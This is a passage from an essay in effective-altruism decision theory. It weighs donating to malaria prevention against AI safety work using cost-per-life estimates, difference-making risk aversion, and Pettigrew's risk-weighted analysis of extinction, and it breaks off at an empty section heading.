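GiveWell's researchers could compare their estimates with actual deaths. In the DRC, they looked at nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, only one of which had recently received nets. Child deaths were lower on the side with the new nets. GiveWell then paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. Surveys also showed how quickly nets wear out. More than 80 per cent of babies under one slept under a net soon after a distribution, about 50 per cent after two years and about 20 per cent after three.

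The cost of saving a life remains quite uncertain. GiveWell estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 per cent, depending on the place. Data on malaria deaths in the DRC are poor. GiveWell calls its overall average of about $5,000 per life a rough estimate.

No one has tested the claim that $10 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. It is similar to a guess that one reader made about extinction risk in general. The estimate that a cut of 0.1 percentage points would cost less than $10 billion came from people who had thought about it for a few hours. One of them later spent a few more hours on it and did not change the estimate. The table shows how much the cost per life saved depends on such guesses, and includes malaria prevention, at $4,500 per life, for comparison.

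| Share of the risk that $10 billion removes | Cost per living person at 1% credence | At 3% | At 10% | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | $125,000 | $41,700 | $12,500 | 28% |
| One hundredth | $12,500 | $4,170 | $1,250 | 2.8% |
| One tenth | $1,250 | $417 | $125 | 0.28% |

If spending $10 billion on AI safety removes only a thousandth of the risk, malaria prevention is the cheaper way to save a life at every credence from 1 to 10 per cent. If it removes a tenth, AI safety is cheaper across that whole range. Someone who accepts either estimate can settle the comparison without deciding whether her credence is 1 or 10 per cent, so she should put at least as much effort into estimating what the work achieves as into estimating the probability of catastrophe.

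Uncertainty about the middle row isn't enough to favour malaria prevention. In a discussion of *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, a reader imagined that $2,000 could save one life from malaria or eight in expectation by reducing extinction risk, but worried that the second figure might be 0.8 instead. If eight and 0.8 are equally likely, the average is 4.4 lives, which is still more than one. A donor needs another reason to prefer malaria prevention, such as a belief that untested estimates are usually too high or a wish to be sure of helping someone.

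### Counting people who don't exist yet

Including seven generations cuts the cost of saving a life to a seventh and lowers the break-even credence from 2.8 to 0.4 per cent. Someone with a credence of 1 per cent would therefore choose malaria prevention if she counted only people now alive, but AI safety if she counted all seven generations. The difference hardly matters to Nanda, because at his credence of 10 to 20 per cent the cost per living person is already between $625 and $1,250. On these guesses, he is right that he doesn't need longtermism to favour AI safety, but many of the people he wants to persuade would need it.

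Future generations count in full only if the catastrophe is permanent. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be about as bad as extinction for people now alive, but the survivors might rebuild. Nanda points out that extinction means that everyone dies, including people in submarines and on remote farms, so it must be less likely than a disaster on a similar scale. Anyone who counts the seven generations should therefore use her credence in extinction or some other irreversible loss.

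Malaria prevention also affects future generations. Another contributor to the discussion of nagging doubts, who wants more people to work on extinction risks, complains that supporters of this work often count the long-run effects of preventing extinction but only the immediate effects of saving lives. If each child saved from malaria has on average one descendant in every later generation, the benefit of malaria prevention also grows by a factor of about seven, and most of the advantage of preventing extinction disappears. The real increase is probably smaller, since parents may have fewer children when more of them survive.

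David Thorstad has a deeper objection to the claim that preventing extinction is worth an astronomical amount. Preventing it this century secures the distant future only if humanity also survives all the centuries in between. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

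**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing this century's risk adds one, raising the total to five. At a risk of 1 per cent, the future is worth 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk again adds exactly one. A higher risk means there is more to prevent but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

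The value of reducing the risk is astronomical only if humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will end in lasting safety. If the risk is 3 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth 300 centuries. Someone might expect the risk to fall that far because a well-designed superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, but that is a further claim, and the 3 per cent estimate does not support it. The worlds that safety work saves may also be worse than average, since they came close to destruction.

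AI safety can still be cost-effective if Thorstad's objection is right. If a century is worth 8 billion lives, removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth 80 million lives, or $125 per life if it costs $10 billion. The figure is the same at any level of risk that stays constant from century to century. It is far below the cost per life of malaria prevention, counting only the immediate effects of preventing malaria, but the calculation doesn't support arguments that rely on 10^52 future people.

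If we ignore future people, we may even have reason to oppose some safety policies. In a later reply to Nanda, a reader imagined that pausing AI development for ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 per cent. This would save about 80 million living people in expectation. But about 680 million people would die during the pause, and the reader assumed that faster medical progress from AI would have saved them all. That is surely too optimistic, but the pause would still lead to more deaths than it prevents if AI would have saved just 12 per cent of them. Nanda replied that most safety work, including his own research into how AI systems work internally, doesn't require a pause.

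### What governments should pay

Governments routinely pay far more than $4,500 to save a life, so the case for public spending on AI safety is easier to make. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies a large increase in spending, even if future generations count for nothing. They combine a 10 per cent risk from AI over the next century with 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. This gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years.

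They propose measures against all three dangers, at a total cost of less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would cut the risk of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety rules. At the lower figure, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Even on these cautious assumptions, the benefits exceed the cost.

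Shulman and Thornley see an advantage in leaving future generations out of the argument. If preventing humanity's extinction mattered as much as some longtermists believe, governments could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens will pay for their own safety, so it supports spending much more than governments do now without requiring such sacrifices.

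A donor has a higher standard to meet. If the measures prevent 5 million deaths worldwide in expectation, they cost up to $80,000 per life saved, about 18 times as much as malaria prevention. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. Only about $10 billion of their budget is for AI, and they don't say how much of the reduction that money would buy. To save lives at the same cost as malaria prevention, the AI spending would have to lower the risk of such a disaster by about 0.044 percentage points.

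Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches similar conclusions with a model of how a society should divide its income between consumption and safety. In a rough version of it, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, which he assumes is at least 0.01
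- the risk itself, which he takes to be 1 per cent
- the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times what she consumes in a year

The product is 1.8 per cent. In his full model, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP under his central assumptions and at least 1 per cent in most of the cases he tries, though it can be zero if the risk is low and the spending ineffective. For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to his business school, Stanford GSB (2026). In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humanity would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of later extinction. Their figure is the value of removing both risks completely, which no one knows how to do.

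Jones's central case assumes that $10 billion would remove far less than a hundredth of the risk. If the United States spent a whole year's GDP on safety, it would remove only a quarter of the risk. At that rate, the first $10 billion removes about a hundredth of 1 per cent, and at a credence of 1 per cent, saving each living person costs about $1 million. Enormous spending can still be justified in his model because he values an American life at $10 million. Someone could therefore support a huge government budget for AI safety and still give all her own money to malaria prevention. She might also work on AI policy, since the government money she helped to redirect would probably not have paid for mosquito nets.

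### More than twice as many people

The field has outgrown Nanda's figure of fewer than 500 people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them do technical research, and the rest work on policy and other non-technical problems. This estimate is probably too low, because one reader knew of dozens of organisations missing from the paper's list. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts yearly growth at 21 per cent for technical work and 30 per cent for the rest. At those rates, the field had about 1,400 workers in 2026 and will have 10,000 by around 2035, so the woman would spend most of her forty-year career in a field of at least that size.

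Philanthropic spending on AI safety has also grown, from about $50 million in 2020, a figure Growiec and Prettner cite, to between $110 million and $130 million in 2024, according to EA Crux Project. At the 2024 rate it would take about eighty years to spend $10 billion, so the next million dollars could easily do more good than an average million of that total. But one reader of Nanda's essay expected others to spend $100 billion on extinction risks over the next century whatever he did. If so, a new donor's money would come after others had paid for the most promising projects.

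The same is true of workers. If each doubling of the field removes the same share of the risk, one more person adds less than half as much to a field of 1,100 as to a field of 500, and a twentieth as much to a field of 10,000. If that share is 5 per cent, the woman with 3 per cent credence does more good by working in AI safety than by donating, until the field reaches nearly 100,000 people. If it is only 0.05 per cent, she does more good in AI safety only while the field has fewer than about 970 people. On that pessimistic assumption, Nanda's argument would have persuaded her in 2022 but not in 2025.

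She may also be taking a job that someone else would have done almost as well. Only 37 per cent of the people who took one training course in 2022 now work full-time in AI safety, according to EA Crux Project, though some of the others may not have wanted to. The same source says the field's training programmes focus too much on producing researchers, so a good manager might add much more than another researcher. A larger field can also help newcomers, because more people can train them and researchers already know which approaches fail.

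Malaria prevention is attracting more money as well. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recently raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it describes this as a one-off surge. GiveWell still expects to find more good programmes than it can fund. For example, the Global Fund, the largest international malaria funder, won't give more than 10 per cent of its malaria money to any one country, which leaves a large gap in the DRC. But if new donors fill the cheapest gaps and the cost of saving a life rises to $6,000, the woman's donations will save 133 people instead of 178, and the break-even credence will fall from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent.

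## Evie's thousand dollars: preferring to be sure of helping

Evie has $1,000 to give away. She is convinced that preventing human extinction does more expected good per dollar than anything else. She also knows that her $1,000 would almost certainly achieve nothing there, since the chance that it decides whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. A global health charity would probably do modest good with the money. Many people in her position choose the health charity and, if pressed, say that extinction prevention is too risky.

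Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, invented Evie to ask what "risky" means here. By giving to the health charity, she only makes her own contribution more certain, and she turns down a chance to reduce the risk of extinction, which threatens everyone. They call this *difference-making risk aversion*, a preference for a surer personal contribution over a riskier one with equal or somewhat higher expected value. The difference she makes is how much better things go than if she had done nothing.

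By risk aversion, people usually mean giving extra weight to the worse ways the world could turn out, which can be a reason to work against extinction. Greaves contrasted this with wanting above all to be certain of making a difference, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*. She said that someone who wants that certainty should stay away from extinction risk, because one person's contribution has a minuscule chance of changing the outcome.

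Some people prefer global health for other reasons. They may doubt that extinction prevention has the higher expected value, think that compassion or justice requires helping the poor first, or treat tiny probabilities as zero. Evie is a test case because she accepts that extinction prevention has the higher expected value and still wants to be sure of helping.

### Evie's odds and a safety worker's odds

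People in AI safety claim much better odds for themselves than one in a trillion trillion. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* describes a calculator in which about 1,100 researchers together lower the risk of catastrophe by either 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on one assumption that nobody has measured. On average, each researcher lowers the risk by 1 in 3.7 million or 1 in 37,000. The 3-point reduction only makes sense if the risk is well above 3 per cent.

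A $1,000 donation does much less than a career to reduce the risk, but its chance of making the difference is still far greater than Evie's. If spending $10 billion removes a hundredth of a 3 per cent risk, $1,000 has about a 1 in 33 billion chance, which is 30 trillion times hers. At her odds, extinction would have to mean the loss of more than 2 × 10^23 lives for her long shot to have a higher expected value than malaria prevention. So a reader who sides with Evie may just be recoiling from the size of these numbers, and that reaction is little guide to a choice between saving 178 lives and a 1 in 3.3 million chance of making the difference.

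Difference-making risk aversion can also decide that choice. Suppose the woman with 3 per cent credence values her contribution at the square root of the number of lives she saves, so that saving four people counts twice as much as saving one. Her malaria donations score √178, or about 13, and saving 8 billion people scores about 89,000. To match the donations, safety work must give her a 1 in 6,700 chance of making a difference, whereas expected value required only 1 in 45 million. Given her 3 per cent credence, she would need a 1 in 200 chance of personally averting a catastrophe that was otherwise coming, and hardly anyone in the field would claim that.

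The square root is only one way to model the attitude, and a milder curve would set a lower bar. But this degree of caution is fairly ordinary, and economists often assume people have it about money. It rules out the career on every estimate so far, so it matters a good deal whether the caution is reasonable.

### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person wouldn't have this attitude. They use "benevolence" to mean wanting the world to go better, whoever brings that about. Their main example involves a fair coin and two ways of helping, A and B. The first table shows how much good the world contains in each case, where x is some small positive amount.

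| Good in the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is 5, A leaves the world with 20 or 10, and B leaves it with 10 or 25. Both are certain to reach at least 10 and have an even chance of reaching at least 20, but only B can reach 25. B therefore stochastically dominates A. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B, since it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings the better result.

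The second table subtracts what would have happened anyway.

| Difference made | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 20 + x |

Now A looks safe and B looks like a gamble that may achieve nothing. With square-root values, A scores √10, or 3.16, and B scores half of √(20 + x), which is 2.5 when x is 5. The averse agent picks A, the dominated option, and goes on picking it as long as

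**½ × √(20 + x) < √10, that is, x < 20**

A footnote in the working paper gives the limit as 2.5, which is correct for a slightly different version that Greaves used in a talk, also called *On the desire to make a difference*. In that version, B adds x on heads as well. The argument needs only some positive x at which the agent prefers A. Such an x exists for any degree of this aversion, provided that small changes in value don't cause sudden jumps in preference.

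B does nothing on heads because the world is already in fairly good shape, and it helps on tails, where help is needed most. AI safety work is similar. At 3 per cent credence, there is a 97 per cent chance that no catastrophe is coming and her work averts nothing. Someone with difference-making risk aversion counts that chance against the work, even though the absence of a catastrophe would be wonderful news. Jon, another of the paper's characters, takes this attitude further. He is going to help after a landslide, and he hopes it is severe rather than mild because he would save six people instead of two, even though 14 would die instead of one.

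Still, the example doesn't show that Evie's own choice is dominated. B dominates A only because heads was already better than tails by 10, the same amount that A adds. Malaria prevention and extinction prevention lack that exact match, and if Evie knew roughly how good the rest of the world was, neither would dominate the other. Great uncertainty about the rest of the world could make extinction prevention dominant, as in Tarsney's argument, but surely not at odds of one in a trillion trillion. The objection is stronger against the woman choosing a career, whose chance is perhaps one in a few million, than against Evie.

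### Two cautious givers

The other objection involves two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does a little harm, say the equivalent of losing half a life. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that if both go ahead, exactly one succeeds.

With square-root values, the safe project scores √1.5, or 1.22, and the risky one scores half of √4, which is 1. Both men therefore choose the safe project, and together they do as much good as saving three lives. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have saved four for certain. Talking it over wouldn't help, because each man would still face an even chance of saving nobody himself, even if he knew the other would take the risk.

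Well-meaning people can also get a bad joint result because of mistaken beliefs. Two friends who can't phone each other may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrong about the other. Rio and Renzo make no mistake about the facts, so Greaves and colleagues blame the preference itself, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive. In her talk, Greaves said one could resist it because neither person can make both of them act differently, so it's not obvious that either has failed in benevolence. She thinks the coin argument is harder to resist because only one person is choosing.

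Rio and Renzo could avoid the bad result by being cautious about what they achieve as a pair. The same change would matter in AI safety. Suppose 1,100 people like the woman with 3 per cent credence could together remove a third of the risk, or one percentage point. Each has a 1 in 110,000 chance of making the difference, far below the 1 in 6,700 she would need under her square-root caution, so they all choose malaria prevention and together save about 196,000 people. If they applied the same square root to what the whole group achieves, they would choose safety work, as they would whenever it removed more than about a sixth of the risk.

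The comparison with Rio and Renzo is imperfect, because their gambles offset each other and these 1,100 people are all betting on the same event. If no catastrophe is coming, the entire group achieves nothing. By being bold together, they save far more lives in expectation, about 80 million, but they aren't guaranteed to save any. Once people count what a group achieves, it is also hard to say why the group should be the AI safety field rather than everyone trying to do good. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads to plain benevolence.

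### Odds that nobody can check

Researchers can test a health programme in trials, but a person may have to guess her chance of helping with AI risk, and that may bother her more than the chance being small. Psychologists and economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, and they have the same preference when the prize is for drawing black.

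This reason to avoid AI safety is also about one's own contribution. Nobody knows the odds of extinction anyway, and there's no reason to think one more safety researcher makes them harder to know. Avoiding unknown odds can also lead people to a worse joint result. Suppose one person saves lives if a black ball is drawn and another if a red one is. A win saves ten people with the known urn and 12 with the unknown urn. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, and 12 people live whatever the mix of balls. But if each thinks the unknown urn might give her only a 40 per cent chance and plans for the worst, she counts it as saving 4.8 people, against five for the known urn. Both then choose the known urn, and only ten people live.

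The coin argument has no counterpart here, because someone can dislike unknown odds and still never choose a dominated option. Greaves said that this attitude may be easier to defend than difference-making risk aversion. A woman who distrusts her 3 per cent estimate has a somewhat better excuse for choosing malaria prevention than one who trusts it and dislikes the gamble. But the excuse relies on looking only at near-term effects, because no trial has measured how saving a child affects the world over the next few centuries.

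### Why someone might want to have helped

Greaves and colleagues claim that the risk-averse form of wanting to make a difference conflicts with benevolence, but they don't call the desire itself immoral, and they leave open that other things matter morally. They suspect that many people who want to make a difference are really after a meaningful life. Someone whose donations save hundreds of children has done something significant, whereas someone who devotes her life to preventing a catastrophe that was never coming may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing.

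They answer that this motive tends to undermine itself. Most people who reason this way hoped to find meaning by doing good for others. If they learn that their caution works against that goal, it should start to look like a poor source of meaning. That seems right for someone whose only aim was to help others. It is less persuasive against a woman who also wants interesting work, evenings with her children, and a visible achievement for her own satisfaction.

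Defenders of difference-making risk aversion also deny that it has to be self-regarding. Imagine that a large donor moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to helping farmed insects, believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the insects can feel anything. Onlookers may protest that the money is almost certainly doing nothing, even though protesting adds no meaning to their own lives. Similarly, if humanity spent everything it had on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen, many people would call it a tragic waste. They would be right, but every fire insurance premium paid on a house that doesn't burn down is also a waste in hindsight. People choosing a career can't make that judgement because they don't know how things will turn out.

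A different defence appeals to moral luck. If two people drive home drunk and one of them kills a child, most of us judge that driver more harshly, although both took the same risk. Perhaps saving someone likewise has a worth that merely trying lacks. But a person who cares too much about being the cause ends up like the paper's Jacinta, who dives in to save a drowning child so that a better-placed rescuer can't get there first. Defenders can avoid this by saying it matters that somebody makes a difference, not who does. But then the woman has no special reason to prefer her own safe contribution to somebody else's.

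The most practical defence treats the attitude as a rule of thumb. People know far more about what their own actions change than about how much good the whole world contains, so they may do best by looking for actions that will very probably help. But judging extinction prevention requires considering how the world will go without it, which the rule leaves out.

### Repairing the view

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to the attitude but accepts that its usual form fails, because it gives doing nothing a special status by measuring every action against it. Suppose a coin is tossed, and a tornado will strike on heads if you stay at home and on tails if you go out. The danger is the same either way. But measured against staying at home, going out is an even gamble between preventing a tornado and causing one, so someone with this attitude stays in. Since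 nearly every action has unpredictable side effects, the attitude could favour doing nothing, in which case Evie shouldn't fund malaria prevention either.

This caution also has strange results when other people's plans are at stake. If Evie persuaded a large funder to switch from extinction prevention to global health, there would be a small chance that humanity would die out as a result. Compared with the funder's existing plan, that is a terrible risk. So the same caution that leads Evie to give her own $1,000 to global health is a reason for her not to recommend that choice to the funder.

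St Jules suggests several repairs. One is to give less than proportional weight to very large harms as well as very large benefits, for example with the arctangent function, which flattens out in both directions. This makes paralysis less likely, but it doesn't answer the coin argument. If we take the arctangent of the differences in the table, A scores 1.47 and B never scores more than 0.79, so the agent prefers A however large x is.

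Another repair does solve the problem. It ranks each option's results from worst to best, then compares worst with worst and best with best. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. A now improves on doing nothing by 10 and 10, and B by 10 and 10 + x, so the agent chooses B. But as St Jules acknowledges, these are no longer differences the agent would actually make, because the comparison pairs heads under one option with tails under another.

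Another proposal is to measure every option against every other, instead of treating inaction as the baseline. This can reverse a cautious person's preference for the safe option. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a 1 in a million chance of saving a million. Compared with the long shot, the safe option has a 1 in a million chance of losing almost a million lives, and a cautious person may dread that more than she dislikes probably achieving nothing. St Jules finds that on some versions of the proposal, caution favours long shots even more strongly than expected value does. So the wish to make a difference supports Evie's choice only if she measures from doing nothing and cares about the difference she herself makes.

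### Knowing that a career helped

A woman who goes into AI safety will probably never find out whether she helped. If she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3 per cent and none happens, the most likely explanation is that none was coming. Even if one was, she will rarely be able to tell whether her work stopped it. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* asks whether lowering the probability of a catastrophe should itself count as making a difference. If it does, she can be much more confident of having made one. But her 3 per cent partly reflects her uncertainty about how hard AI is to control, and if control turns out to be easy, there was little risk for her to lower.

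If she wants to look back and be fairly sure that particular people are alive because of her, the malaria donations suit her much better, and she is entitled to give that some weight. But on the hopeful estimate of 1 in 3.3 million, safety work saves about 2,400 people in expectation and the donations save 178, so choosing the donations means giving up more than 2,200 expected lives. If she thinks the hopeful estimate is more than about thirteen times too high, she gives up no expected lives by donating. Otherwise, she is trading other people's chances of survival for her own peace of mind, and it would be misleading to call that the cautious way to help them.

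Her need for visible results can also affect how much good she does. If she would get discouraged and quit after five years without them, she should count five years of safety work in her estimate, not forty. A modest regular donation might keep her going. Giving $2,000 a year to malaria prevention out of a safety researcher's salary would add up to $80,000 over forty years and save about 18 people.

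## Two charities and a risk-averse donor: fearing the worst outcomes

A homeowner who buys fire insurance expects to lose money on it, because her premiums have to cover the insurer's costs as well as other people's fires. She buys it because losing the house would be far worse than losing the premiums. *Risk aversion about outcomes* applies the same caution to the world as a whole, by giving extra weight to the worse ways it could turn out. Evie was instead cautious about whether her own thousand dollars would help.

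Rethink Priorities compares an option with a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people to one with a 1 per cent chance of saving 900. The first saves more people in expectation, 9.9 against 9, but someone who especially wants to avoid 900 deaths might choose the second. Such a person seems to have more reason than most to prevent an AI catastrophe, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) that she may have less. His reason is that humanity's survival is also a gamble, since it could lead to a long future full of misery, which would be worse than extinction.

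### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, *risk-weighted expected utility*. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives a clear version of the formula. For three outcomes with values u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, it is

**u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)**

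The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. The function represents the person's attitude to risk. If r leaves every probability unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r squares each probability, an even chance gets a weight of only 0.25, so worse outcomes count for more.

Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an expected value of 50. If she squares probabilities, the second reserve scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she chooses the first. Pettigrew mostly uses a milder function, r(p) = p^1.5, which gives the second reserve a score of 35. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks it is reasonable, but close to the limit,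 to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. That would lower the second reserve's score to 17.

Suppose, for the woman with 3 per cent credence, that the 8 billion people now alive will either all survive or all die. Under Pettigrew's function, the 97 per cent chance of survival gets a weight of 0.955, so the catastrophe counts as if its probability were 4.5 per cent. She values a small cut in the risk at about 1.48 times its expected value, while saving 178 people for certain is still worth 178 lives to her. Safety work now matches her malaria donations if its chance of making a difference is 1 in 66 million, compared with 1 in 45 million under expected value. Near Buchak's limit, 1 in 110 million is enough. The comparison with insurance holds in this simple case, but risk aversion matters much less than the disagreement about what safety work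 achieves.

### A gamble on the long future

Pettigrew's donor can keep her money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to prevent extinction and improve the future, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of very happy human life. A future in which ten billion people live very happily for a billion years is worth 10^19 of these years. He also assumes that misery can be as bad as happiness is good.

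| Future | Value | Probability if she keeps her money | Change if she gives to the Fund (in ten-billionths) | Change if she gives to the Foundation (in ten-billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Middling | 10^13 | nearly 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

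The Fund makes misery slightly more likely because it may secure a long future without making that future happy. Even so, its expected value is 2 billion happy years, and a donor who goes by expected value should support it.

Pettigrew's risk function reverses this. It cuts the weight of the long happy future from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, and raises the weight of the long miserable one from 1 in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. The better odds of a happy future are now worth only 4.5 million happy years, while the extra risk of misery takes away 1.5 billion. Keeping the money is therefore better than giving it to the Fund, and giving it to the Foundation is best.

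He calls this level of risk aversion mild, since Sheila would prefer a sure 35 species to an even chance of 100. But the function reduces an even chance by less than a third and a one in a million chance by a factor of 1,000, so the argument depends mostly on his assumption that a long happy future is extremely unlikely.

The table also assumes that one donation can raise the chance of a long miserable future by a tenth. Pettigrew dropped that assumption in a revised paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), where preventing extinction makes every other future more likely in proportion to its existing probability. He puts extinction at 1 in 100, the long happy future at 1 in 100,000 and the long miserable one at 1 in 10 million, and the reversal still holds. It also holds for every other probability of extinction he tries.

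The reversal is more sensitive to the odds of a happy future. In the revised model, with r(p) = p^1.5, it occurs roughly when the probability of long misery exceeds the probability of long happiness raised to the power 1.5. If long happiness has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the reversal requires misery to be only about a three-hundredth as likely. If long happiness has a 10 per cent chance, misery must be nearly a third as likely, at about 3 per cent. Someone who expects humanity to flourish if it survives can therefore be risk averse in Pettigrew's sense and still want to prevent extinction.

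Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to give to a Quiet End Foundation. In the first paper he says he can't find the mistake in the argument but hopes there is one. He also says the argument's existence casts doubt on similar arguments for putting the far future first. In the revised paper he says he doesn't know what to conclude, and hopes readers will think harder about how attitudes to risk should affect moral choices.

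### Better ways to avoid misery

Even a donor who accepts the model has better options than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that she could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, any given reduction in the probability of misery is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

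Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that any realistic attempt would probably involve violence and raise the risk of long-term misery. One of their examples is faster progress towards advanced AI, which might disempower humanity without killing it. If AI safety work makes both of the worst futures, extinction and this kind of disempowerment, less likely and has no harmful side effects, it stochastically dominates doing nothing, and even the most cautious donor should welcome it.

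Another reply is that a happy future contains more than happiness. If art and science have value of their own, they make the long happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds that this restores the case for preventing extinction if it multiplies the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5. But if the donor is slightly more risk-averse, with r(p) = p^1.6, even multiplying it by eight isn't enough.

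The theory itself also has critics. Suppose Sheila faces a second choice, in which the risky reserve offers 100 new species exactly when the first risky reserve offers none. If she decides separately each time, she chooses the safe reserve twice and sees 98 species, although taking both risks would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and see 100. Rio and Renzo could not do this so easily, because neither controlled the other's choice. People who give separately to the same causes face much the same difficulty.

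This kind of risk aversion also doesn't eliminate fanaticism, as JKM (2023) notes in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*. Buchak's formula shrinks the weight of a small chance but never sets it to zero, so a large enough payoff can still outweigh everything else. Pettigrew's result depends on a one in a billion chance of an astronomically bad future. If the donor ignored outcomes with a probability of one in a million or less, she would leave out both long futures, and preventing extinction would look better again.

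### Whose attitude to risk counts

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight hikers roped together below a summit. If the leader goes on and falls, she will badly injure them all. Five of the eight, including her, would accept the risk and three would not, but she has no time to ask. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are risk averse, so even a donor who likes risks might have to choose cautiously on humanity's behalf.

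Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent is a more natural explanation of why turning back seems right. They claim only that such a duty fits common intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious, not that it exists. They also doubt that one can defer to people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose you can have a child now, who will face an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and will grow up cautious, or a different child later, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. If you defer to whichever child you have, you should have had the other, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours not waiting.

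Mogensen makes a related objection. He argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires working out how good the gamble is for each person and then combining the results, instead of applying a cautious formula to the world's total welfare. But someone who will exist only if humanity survives doesn't face a gamble between survival and extinction, so we can't work out how good the gamble is for her. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, goes further and rejects risk aversion altogether in choices that affect other people's welfare.

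### If only people now alive count

Mogensen's difficulty does not arise for people now alive, since they exist whatever happens. Each of them has some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and most would presumably want to reduce it. Considering only these people also excludes the long future, and with it the astronomical values that Pettigrew's reversal depends on.

Living people could still suffer a fate worse than death, for example under a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control them. Suppose that such a life would be as bad as a good life is good, and that preventing extinction would make both more likely in proportion to their existing probabilities. With a 3 per cent risk of extinction and Pettigrew's function, preventing it becomes undesirable only if survivors have about a 49 per cent chance of misery. The threshold under expected value is 50 per cent. Risk aversion hardly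 changes it because a good life is now a likely outcome, and the function shrinks large probabilities much less than tiny ones.

Buchak herself reached a conclusion closer to the insurance view. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that people should choose averting extinction over improving health today, but should choose improving health today over raising the odds of a wonderful distant future.

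### Rethink Priorities compares the causes

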